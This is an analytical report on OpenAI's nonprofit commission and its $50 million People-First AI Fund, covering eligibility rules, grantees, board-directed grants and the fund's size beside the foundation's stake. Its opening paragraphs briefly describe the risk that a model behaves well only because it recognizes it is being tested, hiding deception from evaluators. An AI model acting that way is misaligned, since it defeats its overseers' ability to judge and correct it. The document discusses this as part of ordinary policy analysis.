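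Alignment researchers want to supervise models that know or can do more than the people checking them. One method that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe is debate, in which an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself. A person who cannot check the answer directly may still be able to judge which side won. Other researchers work on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs, partly because good behavior in a test may not rule out deception.

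Each approach can miss problems that the other would catch. If a landlord's software rejects exactly the tenants the landlord wants it to reject, it may still treat tenants unfairly. A tenants' group is more likely to notice this than a researcher who checks only whether the software follows instructions. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) argues more generally that a system can do what its operator intends without serving public values, so safety also depends on institutions and democratic accountability. But if a model behaves well only because it recognizes that someone is testing it, a community group that sees only its answers would probably miss the deception. Finding it may require access to the model's internal workings and specialists who can interpret them.

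The Commission's approach is closer to AI ethics research than to AI safety research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. They analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of co-author links were between people in the same camp. Ethics researchers often say that speculation about future catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague to turn into changes to a model. The engineers' complaint applies to much of Priority 7, though its testing center is specific enough to fund.

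Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against drawing such a line. They would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. By that definition, the Commission recommended a fair amount of safety work, such as research on fairness in employment algorithms, though it barely discussed work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini still want funders to judge each project by how much harm it could prevent, and the Commission gave the board no advice on how to compare projects this way.

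OpenAI's documents would have supported a stronger request. Its Charter, a short statement of principles, commits OpenAI to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to encouraging others to use that research. The members quoted the Charter many times but never this pledge. Some lines they credited to the Charter, including one about AI that "elevates humanity and promotes democratic ideals", come from the article on safety and alignment. They cited page numbers as high as 18 for these quotations, so they may have worked from a packet that combined several documents. The same article discusses model deception and how to supervise highly capable systems and shut them down. If the members had the full text, they chose to quote its passages on democracy rather than those on technical research.

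### What the Commission left open

The Commission gave no dollar amounts. It called for a "substantial" emergency fund and a "sustained" investment in the People Sector without saying how large either should be. Newsday noted that OpenAI had not yet disclosed how much of the company the nonprofit would own, which partly excuses the omission. The Commission could still have proposed a share for each priority or a minimum yearly payout as a percentage of assets, which the law did not require of this charity.

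The commission also left many practical decisions to OpenAI. It did not say which "trusted actors" should test AI systems, who would choose the community partners, or how the nonprofit would judge proposals for safety research. It described a funding program rooted in "the real terrain of American life" but did not explain how the program would reach people outside the United States, whom OpenAI's mission also covers. It worded much of the report as optional. For example, it said its governance principles "may include" the items on its list.

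The commission's members set no deadlines for their recommendations, though they called for the emergency fund to launch swiftly. They also did not rank their ten priorities, so the board could fund museums before safety research, or the reverse, and still follow their advice. They came closest to suggesting a starting point in the cover letter, where they noted that other funding was being cut off and told the board it "could start with fast emergency grants" to community organizing, health science and services.

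## How the $50 million fund was designed, July to October 2025

OpenAI released the Commission's report on July 17, 2025, announced a $50 million fund the next day, and opened it to applicants on September 8. In those seven weeks, OpenAI turned a request for emergency aid to struggling community groups into a program for small charities with an interest in AI.

### The July announcement

OpenAI's board replied to the report on July 17 with only a general commitment to a nonprofit with ample resources that would follow its mission and respond to what communities need. The reply contained no budget or plan.

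OpenAI announced the fund in a short post on July 18. It wrote that it would work with partners to use AI in "education, economic opportunity, community organizing, and healthcare", and would also support community-led research and innovation. It called the $50 million an initial sum and said its "new structure" would let it do more, although neither attorney general had yet cleared that structure.

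OpenAI probably knew about the emergency-fund recommendation before it released the report, since a company is unlikely to settle on $50 million overnight. But it had not decided, or at least did not say in its post, who could apply, how large the grants would be, who would choose the recipients, or whether the company or the nonprofit would supply the money. The nonprofit's net assets at the end of 2023 would have covered less than half of the $50 million.

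### The Nonprofit Jam

On the day it released the report, OpenAI held the OpenAI Nonprofit Jam, a one-day training event for charities at ten sites around the country. Its main partners were the Walton Family Foundation, set up by the family behind Walmart, and Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's philanthropic and investment organization. More than 15 regional groups helped run it. OpenAI (2025) counted 996 participants from 695 organizations and about 250 volunteers, more than 100 of them OpenAI employees.

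Three of the ten sites were in California and one was in Delaware, the states whose attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring. The California sites are unsurprising, since OpenAI is based there and it is the most populous state, but Delaware, with about a million people, is a less obvious choice. The Goldhirsh Foundation, a partner in Los Angeles, listed Robert Ross of the Commission as a speaker there.

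Participants practiced writing prompts for ChatGPT and then built something for their own work. The most popular use was grant writing and fundraising. The head of a Latino community center in Wilmington, who had never used ChatGPT before, used it to translate her grant proposals to and from Spanish. Quan Huynh, who runs the Southern California branch of a charity for people with criminal records, built a bot for rehearsing conversations with donors. He said it helped him win a $50,000 commitment from a large financial institution.

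In a survey after the event, 95 percent of respondents said they were likely to use AI in their organizations and 78 percent said they had left with a working tool or process. OpenAI did not report how many people responded. Half said their organizations were already implementing or scaling up AI, so the respondents were not representative of charities that had yet to try it.

OpenAI later cited the Jam as one of the sources of feedback behind the fund, and concluded from it that the biggest obstacle was not knowing where to begin. The event could show that charity staff wanted time and help to learn, but it was a poor way to find out whether charities needed AI training more than help with rent or payroll, because everyone there had come to learn ChatGPT. OpenAI also gave each participant a year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version (OpenAI, 2025). Goldman's suspicion in April that charities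 would end up as OpenAI's customers therefore fits the Jam better than the fund, whose applicants did not have to use any AI product.

### The three funding areas

OpenAI announced the fund's name and timetable on August 28 in *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation* (2025). The company promised unrestricted grants by the end of the year and invited charities with no experience of AI to apply. The areas of interest were now education, economic opportunity, healthcare and community-led research. OpenAI dropped community organizing, which had been on the July list, without explaining why.

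The full call for applications, OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025), followed on September 8. To qualify, an organization had to be working directly in one of these areas:

- AI literacy and public understanding: classes, media projects and other ways for people to learn about AI. OpenAI was particularly interested in practical skills and suggested training teachers, faith leaders, youth mentors or artists who could then explain AI to others.
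- Community innovation: projects in which residents help decide how AI is used in their lives, including its use to improve essential services. OpenAI gave priority to work in places such as schools, libraries and clinics, to projects that young people and other residents helped design, and to groups often left out of new technology, such as older adults and rural communities.
- Economic opportunity: preparing people for future jobs, tools for caregivers and local businesses, and models such as cooperatives. OpenAI preferred projects that would enhance human work over those that would replace it.

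OpenAI took the idea of a quick fund from the emergency fund proposed in the Commission's report, but took most of the subject matter from the report's other recommendations. The literacy area closely follows the Commission's sixth priority, including the references to artists and faith leaders. The cooperatives come from its priorities on economic power.

The September areas omit community-led research, which was still on the August list. They also do not mention research on AI systems, whether to learn how models work or to test them for dangerous behavior. Work on safety as the Commission understood it had a better chance of being funded. A group of tenants and union members who tested screening software for unfair patterns could have argued that they were helping to "guide how AI might be shaped and used in their lives", which is how OpenAI described community innovation.

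### Who could apply

OpenAI published most of the eligibility rules with the call and clarified them two days later, after receiving a number of questions. Together they were:

- The applicant had to be a public charity with its own status under section 501(c)(3) of the U.S. tax code, which covers charities.
- It had to be located in the 50 states or the District of Columbia and do most of its work there. The clarification of September 10 added that all proposed work must focus on the United States.
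- Its annual operating budget had to be below $10 million. OpenAI would "primarily consider" organizations with more than $500,000.
- It could not use the money for regranting, that is, pass it on to other organizations.
- Fiscally sponsored projects, which receive money through another charity because they have no charitable status of their own, could not apply.
- Programs, centers and departments inside larger institutions could not apply either, even if they had separate budgets below $10 million. This was also part of the clarification.
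- Each organization could apply only once.

The $10 million ceiling kept out large universities, hospitals and national charities that employ professional fundraisers. The $500,000 minimum was a preference, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy and the technology site ICTworks reported it as a requirement. A charity with a $400,000 budget that relied on either report would not have known it could apply.

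Very small groups were still at a disadvantage. A neighborhood association with two part-time employees often has no charitable status of its own and gets its money through a fiscal sponsor or a local community foundation. The rules allowed neither. A community foundation such as the San Francisco Foundation, which exists largely to pass money on, could not have taken a grant to do so, although the Commission had wanted such foundations in its regional hubs. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026), the next round admitted some regranting organizations because they can reach grassroots groups that other funders miss.

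The tax rule also excluded labor unions, which have a different tax status, although the Commission had put them at the center of its People Sector. A union's charitable training fund could still qualify. Charities in Puerto Rico, the other U.S. territories and foreign countries were ineligible. In a comment on the ICTworks article about the fund, a reader in Colombia who said he paid for ChatGPT every month asked why his group of 16 nonprofits could not apply.

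### The application and the value of unrestricted money

The form had four questions. Vota (2025), in *Apply Now*, the ICTworks article, reproduced them with their word limits. Applicants described:

1. their organization and its mission, in up to 250 words;
2. the urgent community need they address, how they meet it and how they would use the money, in up to 300 words;
3. their impact over the past 12 months, in up to 300 words, with either the number of people served and one measurable change, or one concrete story;
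4. how they were thinking about AI in relation to their mission, in up to 300 words.

An applicant could therefore answer everything in 1,150 words. Only the last question mentioned AI. Vota advised readers to draft the answers with ChatGPT instead of writing them themselves, and then to check every line.

He also reported that a grant could not exceed 10 percent of the recipient's operating budget. OpenAI's published rules did not list this limit, but Vota had seen the application form and may have found the limit in the online portal. If he was right, the largest possible grant ranged from $50,000 for a charity with a $500,000 budget to just under $1 million for one with a budget just below the $10 million ceiling.

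OpenAI would not discuss individual proposals with applicants, so a charity with no fundraiser could not call to ask whether its idea fit. Connections still helped nonprofits hear about the fund. Adam Hertzman, a Pittsburgh consultant, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) that he had urged clients and contacts to apply because he thought few small and medium-sized nonprofits knew about it. He would have expected more than the roughly 3,000 applicants, given the simple form and the unrestricted money.

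Unrestricted money matters most to charities with little in reserve. A restricted grant pays for a named project, and the charity has to account for the money separately. It usually contributes little to fixed costs such as rent, bookkeeping and the director's salary. Suppose a charity with a $900,000 budget loses a $90,000 city contract that had paid its bookkeeper and part of its rent. If it then wins $90,000 restricted to AI workshops, it still cannot pay the bookkeeper, and it has workshops to run as well. With an unrestricted grant of the same size, it can keep operating as before.

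The funder gives up control in return. OpenAI could choose charities because of their plans for AI but could not make them carry out those plans, so the fund's connection to AI depended on which charities OpenAI picked and what they later chose to do.

### Four hypothetical applicants

The effect of the rules is easiest to see by applying them to particular organizations.

A youth orchestra with its own charitable status and a budget of $900,000 would meet every formal requirement. It could also reasonably claim to fit the funding areas if, for example, it proposed having its young musicians help design a practice tool. A similar group, the Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh, applied with Hertzman's help. It proposed to study whether it could develop two apps, one of which would record rehearsals and match the conductor's comments to the relevant passages. The Chronicle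 of Philanthropy reported that the group received $90,000, or 10 percent of its annual budget, which is consistent with the limit Vota described.

A university alignment lab is ineligible regardless of the quality of its research because it is a center inside a larger institution, even if it spends only $2 million a year and is run separately in practice. The university could not apply on its behalf either, because almost every research university has a budget far above $10 million.

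Suppose three researchers test AI models for dangerous capabilities and receive their funding through a registered charity that handles payroll and accounts. Their project would also be ineligible because it is fiscally sponsored. The charity could apply for its own work if it was small enough and fit one of the fund's areas, but the researchers would need their own charitable status to apply themselves. Getting that status commonly takes months, and applications were open for one month.

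An independent safety research charity with a $3 million budget could apply, provided it worked mainly in the United States. Under the limit Vota reported, it could receive up to $300,000. But research on how a model's internal computations produce deceptive answers would not fit any of the funding areas, because it doesn't teach the public about AI, help residents shape a local service or prepare anyone for a job.

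If that charity also ran, say, workshops on AI risks for high school teachers, it could apply as an AI literacy organization and, because the grant was unrestricted, spend the money on its research. The reviewers would still have to choose it over charities whose main work was AI literacy.

The formal rules would also have excluded a university center that taught AI to retirees or a fiscally sponsored after-school club, so they were not aimed at safety research. Rules like these are a simple way to direct money to small, established charities. The obstacle for the independent safety charity, though, was OpenAI's choice of subjects. OpenAI could have added independent testing of AI systems as a fourth area without changing any of the formal rules.

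### How the fund differed from the Commission's proposal

OpenAI followed the Commission's emergency proposal most closely on speed and trust. It opened applications less than two months after the report, kept the form short and promised to pay grants by the end of the year. It let recipients decide how to use the money and looked for organizations that communities already relied on.

This schedule was fast for a large foundation but slow for an emergency, since a charity that ran out of money in August could not have received anything for months. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) had wanted the fund to "triage" the gap left by other donors, but OpenAI did not ask whether applicants had lost funding, so a financially secure charity was as eligible as one about to close. If grants were limited to 10 percent of a recipient's budget, they could not have rescued a charity that had lost a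 third of its income.

OpenAI added the link to AI. From the first announcement, it described AI as the means of helping communities, and all three areas in the September call involved AI. The requirement was loose in practice, because applicants needed no experience with AI and the second question on the form was still about an urgent community need. A food bank, for example, could qualify if it discussed AI in its application.

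The Commission had also asked for community partners to help design the fund. OpenAI pointed to the listening sessions, the Jam and its conversations with groups such as the American Federation of Teachers, a union, but it named no community organization that had helped write the rules or choose the funding areas. It did look for co-design in applicants' projects. The closest the fund came to outside design was the role of Daniel Zingale, the Commission's convener. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Announcing the initial People-First AI Fund grantees*, he helped turn the recommendations into a working program, and he and other Commission members later helped review applications.

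OpenAI did not bar the movement-building groups that the Commission had wanted to support. PICO California, an organizing network, received a grant even though it belonged to the coalition that had fought the restructuring. But after July OpenAI no longer named organizing as a purpose of the fund, so such groups had to present their work as literacy, innovation or economic opportunity.

OpenAI also left out climate work, "critical scientific innovation" and rapid responses to "emerging harms", all of which the Commission had suggested for the emergency fund. A safety research group could have cited either of the last two to argue that its work qualified.

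## Who received the first $50 million

The nonprofit, by then renamed the OpenAI Foundation, announced the fund's first recipients on December 3, 2025. It awarded $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 charities that had answered the open call. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described this as the largest outside philanthropic commitment OpenAI had made. The other $9.5 million went in 2026 to six organizations that the board chose outside the open call.

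### The size of the open-call grants

The average open-call grant was about $195,000. The OpenAI Foundation published the recipients' names and the states they serve, but not individual grant amounts, so the known amounts come from recipients who talked to reporters. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget. Joseph Tomás McKellar, executive director of the faith-based organizing network PICO California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the network was due to receive $450,000. If the foundation capped grants at 10 percent of a recipient's budget, as Vota reported, PICO's budget must have been at least $4.5 million.

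The foundation counted nearly 3,000 applicants and funded about 7 percent of them. The Associated Press, in an article carried by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, put the number of applicants at more than 3,000.

The foundation promised to pay the money by the end of 2025. It reported about $41 million in grants for that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so the open-call grants made up nearly all of its giving. The figure also suggests that the foundation paid on schedule, although charities can report a grant in the year they promise it and pay it later.

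### How the foundation chose

Daniel Zingale, who had convened the Commission, worked on the selection with outside grantmaking experts, advisors and other Commission members. They read every application and drew up a shortlist, in what the OpenAI Foundation called a "multi-step, independent human review and screening process". The reviewers may well have been independent, but the foundation's board made the final decisions, and nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board.

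The reviewers had only eight weeks between the close of applications on October 8 and the announcement. If every applicant had used the full 1,150 words the form allowed, the reviewers would have had more than three million words to read. The short form made this feasible but gave them little evidence for comparing a food bank with a dance company, for example. The foundation did not publish scores, the reviewers' names or the reasons for individual choices.

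The Dolores Huerta Foundation, started by Commission member Dolores Huerta, received a grant. Its work is close to what the Commission had wanted to fund, so it could have won the grant on its merits. But the OpenAI Foundation did not say which Commission members had reviewed applications or whether they had recused themselves when they had ties to an applicant. Radio Bilingüe, the network on which Huerta had discussed the Commission's work, also received a grant.

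Some recipients also had ties to OpenAI's business partners. A commenter called LeahC on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to the SOVA Innovation Hub, a coworking and training center in a Virginia town of about 8,000 people. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, is the hub's founding partner and anchor tenant. LeahC did not know whether such overlaps were deliberate. They might only reflect who had been invited to OpenAI's nonprofit events and could apply at short notice.

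PICO California found the process easier than at many other grant makers. McKellar said that the application was relatively light and that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to all charities. PICO, which belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, planned to keep pressing the foundation to give more.

### What the recipients do

The foundation did not sort its list by subject, and it described only 18 of the 208 recipients. The table below puts each recipient in one category based on its name and, for those 18, the foundation's description. Many groups do several kinds of work, so the numbers are approximate. For example, the Boys and Girls Clubs count under young people, and a youth orchestra counts under the arts.

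| Main purpose, judging by name or description | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Community, faith, immigrant and civic groups, including legal aid | 51 |
| Young people and education, including libraries | 35 |
| Arts and culture | 17 |
| Health, disability, food, housing and care | 15 |
| Jobs, business and income | 15 |
| Journalism and media | 13 |
| Not clear from the name | 62 |

The last row is large because small charities often have names that don't describe their work, such as Diakonia, Milpa or Social Creatures. Sorting the 62 in that row by what they do would raise the other numbers and could change their order, especially among the four smaller categories.

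The community groups include the Midtown Utica Community Center in New York State, a Presbyterian synod, a Sikh civil-rights organization and the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino. The arts recipients include the Illinois Philharmonic Orchestra, a contemporary ballet company in Washington, D.C., and St. Ann's Warehouse, a theater in New York City. The open call had not listed the arts as a funding area, although the Commission had made them one of its priorities.

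Three recipients have names that refer to giving people an income: Capitalists for Shared Income, the Income Movement Foundation and the Income to Support All Foundation. A fourth, Springboard to Opportunities in Mississippi, created what the foundation called the country's first and longest-running guaranteed income initiative. These grants are the closest the fund came to the Commission's idea of an AI dividend, though the open call asked only for "cooperative and shared-value models", not cash payments.

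The Associated Press found that few of the recipients were dedicated to technology. Only nine recipients have names that refer to code, computers, engineering, STEM or anything digital, and no name mentions AI.

### Where they work

The foundation listed one state, or the District of Columbia, for 170 of the recipients and several states for the other 38.

| Area served | Recipients |
|---|---|
| California only | 71 |
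| New York only | 16 |
| Pennsylvania only | 11 |
| Washington State only | 7 |
| Colorado, Michigan or North Carolina only | 5 each |
| New Mexico only | 4 |
| Georgia, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Oregon or Texas only | 3 each |
| Alabama, Delaware, Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi, Montana, Rhode Island or Virginia only | 2 each |
| One of 11 other states or the District of Columbia only | 1 each |
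| Several states | 38 |

California has about 12 percent of the U.S. population but 42 percent of the recipients that serve a single state. Another 24 recipients serve California and other places, bringing the total there to 95. Texas and Florida, the next largest states, together have more than 50 million people but only five single-state recipients.

The foundation acknowledged that Californian charities were "well represented" and attributed this to its commitment to its home state. The Commission had also held its listening sessions in California, so charities there were more likely to have heard of the fund. Without a count of applicants by state, outsiders cannot tell whether Californian charities applied more often or were more likely to receive a grant when they applied.

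Delaware's two recipients are a housing charity and the Delaware Alliance for Nonprofit Advancement, which supports the state's other nonprofits. Delaware's attorney general had just reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, but the list does not show that the state got special treatment. Two is a high number for a state of about a million people, but Montana and Rhode Island are about the same size and also have two each.

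In *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, the post that started the forum discussion, Larks (2025) saw no real criterion for the grants except getting money into as many politicians' constituencies as possible. The recipients' locations only partly support this. Single-state recipients are spread over 33 states and the District of Columbia, and three others, including the News Literacy Project, serve the whole country. But 17 states, including Arizona, Indiana and Missouri, have no recipient of their own. A funder that mainly wanted to reach every state's politicians could easily have moved a few of California's 71 grants to those states.

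Another commenter on the forum, NickLaing, thought global health charities were probably doing 10 to 1,000 times as much good as most of the recipients. The open call's rules limited the fund to the United States, so it could not have paid for work in poor countries.

### What the recipients planned to do

Ten of the foundation's 18 descriptions, which were presumably meant to show the fund at its best, mention AI. The charities in the other eight include Warriors & Quiet Waters, which takes combat veterans into nature in Montana to help them recover a sense of purpose; Amigos Together for Kids, a Miami charity that works to prevent child abuse; and Maui Roots Reborn, which gives legal and financial help to immigrants in Hawaii after disasters. These charities had all answered a question about AI on the application form, but the foundation evidently did not consider their answers the most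 important thing about them.

Of the ten recipients with a stated link to AI, six were still "exploring" what to do with it:

- Camai Community Health Center, which treats patients in remote parts of Alaska, was considering how AI could improve primary care.
- Healthy Archuleta, in rural Colorado, wanted to see whether AI could help its food hub, where local producers, consumers and entrepreneurs find one another.
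- The Arc of Madison County, in Alabama, was looking at AI for the education and careers of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities.
- Be Loud Studios, a youth radio project in Louisiana, hoped to bring young people's views into the debate about AI and mental health.
- 3 Dots Downtown, an arts center in Pennsylvania, was thinking about workshops on AI literacy, art and professional development.
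- Springboard to Opportunities was examining how AI affects the residents of subsidized housing whom it serves.

Other grantees had already started work on AI education. The Tribal Education Departments National Assembly, a Native-run group based in Oklahoma, was teaching AI literacy to strengthen tribal sovereignty. In South Texas, the Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement was adding AI and technology courses to the job training it offers low-income students. STEM From Dance combines dance with lessons on AI for girls of color in seven states.

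More is known about the Pittsburgh orchestra's plan than about any other recipient's. The orchestra wanted to explore a rehearsal app that would bookmark the recording when the conductor gave a cue. Lindsey Nova, the executive director, said the app would not replace the conductor or the work of learning an instrument. Her staff already used ChatGPT to draft text, which she had mentioned in the application. She was shocked that the foundation had chosen her group.

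Plans like these fit a fund for charities that are new to AI, and most of them are cheap to try. The money is unrestricted, so the plans are not binding. The orchestra, for example, could decide after a month that the app is impractical and spend the rest of its $90,000 on music teachers.

### No recipient from AI safety

None of the 208 recipients is known for AI safety research or technical evaluation of AI models, and none has a name or description that mentions either. Six organizations concerned with AI risk or governance took part in the Commission's consultation, including the Alignment Research Center and AI Now, but none of them is on the list.

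It is less clear whether any of the grants went to AI policy work. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, the Digital Justice Lab and the National Institute for Workers' Rights might do some, since their names suggest an interest in how technology affects elections, rights or jobs, but the foundation did not describe any of them. Even if all three spent their grants entirely on AI policy, they would be only three of the 208 recipients.

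The foundation did not name unsuccessful applicants, so it is unknown whether any safety group applied. Many probably did not, given the call's subjects and eligibility rules. The open-call list alone cannot show whether the foundation's directors would have turned down safety research if they had been free to choose it. The Board-directed grants are better evidence of that.

### The Board-directed grants

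The OpenAI Foundation had said in December that the remaining $9.5 million would support organizations "already advancing transformative AI work" in areas such as health. It named the recipients in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), which dates from between late March and mid-June 2026. The foundation was still promising to announce the final wave "soon" in an update that Fortune (2026) covered on March 25, and it made the announcement before the June 15 opening of the next round of applications.

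Five of the six recipients work in health:

- **CareMessage** sends health information and appointment support by text message to low-income patients. It has reached 22 million people since 2012 and is adding AI to its platform.
- **Dollar For** helps patients apply for the financial assistance that hospitals offer. It has cleared over $150 million in medical debt for more than 47,000 patients and wants to use AI to reach $1 billion.
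- **Every Cure** looks for new uses for approved drugs. Its AI system scores about 3,000 drugs against some 18,500 diseases, which makes more than 55 million possible pairs, and specialists then examine the most promising ones. The grant is meant to help it double the number it can evaluate.
- **The Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research**, at Boston Children's Hospital, is building a low-cost AI assistant that helps clinicians reanalyze the genetic data of patients with undiagnosed rare diseases.
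- **OCHIN** provides digital tools to more than 2,200 community and rural care sites in 42 states. It is starting a national program to help their staff and patients use AI.

The sixth, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, supports local news. It will work with the news company Axios and others to train local journalists to use AI responsibly, with a focus on underserved communities.

The foundation did not disclose the individual amounts of the Board-directed grants. They averaged nearly $1.6 million, about eight times the average open-call grant. They also appear to be more closely tied to specific projects. The foundation had stressed that all the open-call grants were unrestricted, but it did not use that word for the Board-directed ones, and it described what Every Cure and Lenfest would do with theirs. All six recipients planned to build AI tools or help others use them, whereas many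 of the open-call recipients had barely begun to think about AI.

Some of these organizations were well established. OCHIN had led a research program, funded by the National Institutes of Health, in which it awarded six projects roughly $500,000 each to develop AI for underserved patients, according to AIM-AHEAD, the consortium behind the program. Lenfest was already a partner of OpenAI, which had joined Microsoft in funding an earlier Lenfest program on AI in local newsrooms. Each company had promised $2.5 million in cash and the same amount in software credits. Axios (2025) reported that OpenAI was also paying for four new local newsrooms at Axios, Lenfest's training partner under the new grant. The journalism grant thus extended relationships that OpenAI had built for its own reasons, including its deals with about 20 media organizations.

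The foundation explained its choices differently, saying that health and local media had been among the strongest themes of the first wave. It said health had stood out both in the problems communities described and in the solutions charities were exploring. The list of open-call recipients partly supports this. At least 13 work in journalism or media, and health charities are easy to find. But community groups and youth programs were more common, and neither got a Board-directed grant. The foundation had also singled out health for the Board-directed money in December, on the day it announced the first wave.

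### What the second wave shows about eligibility

The board did not hold these six organizations to the rules of the open call. The clearest case is the Manton Center, which is part of a major hospital. The open call excluded centers inside larger institutions, and the hospital's budget is far above the $10 million limit. OCHIN, with its national network, was probably too large as well.

The board set aside the eligibility rule for a hospital's research center, so it could also have done so for a university's alignment lab, or supported a small team of model testers without its own charitable status. Eligibility may help explain why there are no safety researchers among the 208 open-call recipients, but it cannot explain their absence from the six Board-directed grants.

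The foundation's description of the second wave did not rule out AI safety work either. The foundation said it would prioritize projects "with the potential to scale and create durable public benefit" and mentioned health only as an example. A charity that developed a reliable test for dangerous behavior in AI models, and let every developer and regulator use it, could have met that standard.

The directors might have answered that safety research belonged in another program. In October 2025 the foundation had committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience. In its March 2026 update, it included AI model safety under resilience and said it would support independent testing and foundational research. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba was to lead that work. A director who knew of these plans could reasonably have seen no need to spend part of a small community fund on safety research.

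But this reasoning also applies to health, the other half of the $25 billion commitment, and health received five of the six grants. Drug repurposing at Every Cure and genetic diagnosis at the Manton Center are biomedical research, which a large health program could have paid for. A separate program did not keep the board from using the People-First AI Fund for health, so it is not enough to explain why the board left out safety.

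The foundation's own account suggests a simpler explanation. The open call had not asked for safety research, so if the directors took the second wave's themes from applications to the first, they were unlikely to find it there. The subjects chosen in September 2025 would then have shaped the Board-directed grants too, even though the open call's formal rules no longer applied. This is an inference from the foundation's stated reasons, and six grants are too few to show how the directors regarded safety research in general.

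### Results so far

As of early December 2026, no recipient appears to have published results that it attributes to its grant. The patient numbers from CareMessage and Dollar For cover work they did before they received the money. The OpenAI Foundation announced the next group of recipients on October 1 in *Supporting Communities* (2026) and said it was building on "lessons from the 2025 Fund".

It is early to expect many results. The open-call recipients have had their money for about a year, and the Board-directed ones for less. Several of the known projects were meant only to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. Unrestricted money also makes results hard to trace. If a youth center uses its grant to keep a counselor it would otherwise have laid off, that benefit will not show up as a result of an AI fund.

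The application form asked charities about their impact over the past year, and the foundation could ask the 208 recipients the same question again and compare the answers. A charity that first answered with a story, though, would have no earlier number to compare. Some of the Board-directed recipients have set themselves clearer targets. Dollar For aims to reach $1 billion in cancelled medical debt, and Every Cure can count the drugs it evaluates.

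## The grants beside the nonprofit's wealth and OpenAI's spending on outside safety research

The $50 million OpenAI promised in July 2025 was more than three times the cash its nonprofit had held at the start of the year. By the time the first grants went out that December, the restructuring had made the nonprofit the richest charity in the United States, and $50 million was a tiny fraction of its assets.

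### The fund beside the stake

The fund equaled about 0.04 percent of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake, which OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* on October 28, 2025, when the restructuring was complete. At the same rate, a household with $1 million would give $385.

The nonprofit's 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained in December 2026, listed a higher figure. According to the Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation ended 2025 with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. That put it ahead of Harvard, the Kaiser Permanente hospitals and the Gates Foundation. The equity had gained about $10 billion on paper in two months, 200 times the size of the fund. These are all estimates because OpenAI's shares do not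 trade on a stock exchange. The rights are particularly hard to value because they pay off only if the share price rises enormously.

| Measure | Amount | How the $50 million fund compares |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the company, October 2025 | about $130 billion | 0.04 percent |
| Stake and share rights, end of 2025 | about $167 billion | 0.03 percent |
| 5 percent of the October stake | $6.5 billion | 0.8 percent |
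| 5 percent of the year-end total | about $8.4 billion | 0.6 percent |
| The nonprofit's cash, end of 2024 | $14.1 million | 3.5 times as much |
| The nonprofit's grants in 2024 | $7.6 million | 6.6 times as much |

The fund was much larger than the nonprofit's recent giving, which was $2.6 million in 2023. But the nonprofit had once spent as much as the fund's total in a single year. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax data, lists $51.5 million in spending for 2018, when the nonprofit still ran the research laboratory itself. Its spending fell to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary.

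### What a 5 percent payout would have been

Under the 5 percent rule, a private foundation with $130 billion would have to pay out $6.5 billion a year, or nearly $18 million a day, so the entire fund would have covered less than three days. The requirement for 2025 would have been much lower, perhaps a little over $1 billion if only the new stake counted, because the nonprofit held that stake for just two months of the year. Foundations also have until the end of the following year to pay.

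The OpenAI Foundation is tax-exempt as a public charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring.

A charity can qualify as a public charity by getting at least a third of its support from the public over five years. "Support" here means mostly donations and investment income. OpenAI's nonprofit reported in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 that $7.69 million of its $8.87 million in total support since 2020, or 86.75 percent, came from public donations. The calculation excludes the value of a charity's assets and any gains from selling them. A charity can therefore pass with a $130 billion stake and only $4,433 in new donations, the amount the nonprofit received in 2024.

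Dividends do count as support, however, and they don't come from the public. Another $14 million or so in dividends over those five years would have lowered the nonprofit's public share to about a third. The nonprofit might still have qualified in other ways, but its status could become harder to defend if the company starts paying large dividends.

The nonprofit's status also affects how much of OpenAI it can own. A private foundation generally cannot own more than 20 percent of a business, counting its insiders' shares, and the nonprofit owns 26 percent of OpenAI. Even as a private foundation, it might have argued that its stake should not count toward the payout, since the law exempts assets that a foundation uses directly for its charitable purpose. The $6.5 billion is therefore best read as a measure of what other large foundations would have to give, not as money that OpenAI legally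 owed.

### An "embarrassingly small" amount

Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a large California grant maker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits" compared with OpenAI's resources. He also worried about the precedent set by an institution that calls itself a foundation, controls $130 billion and has no duty to distribute it.

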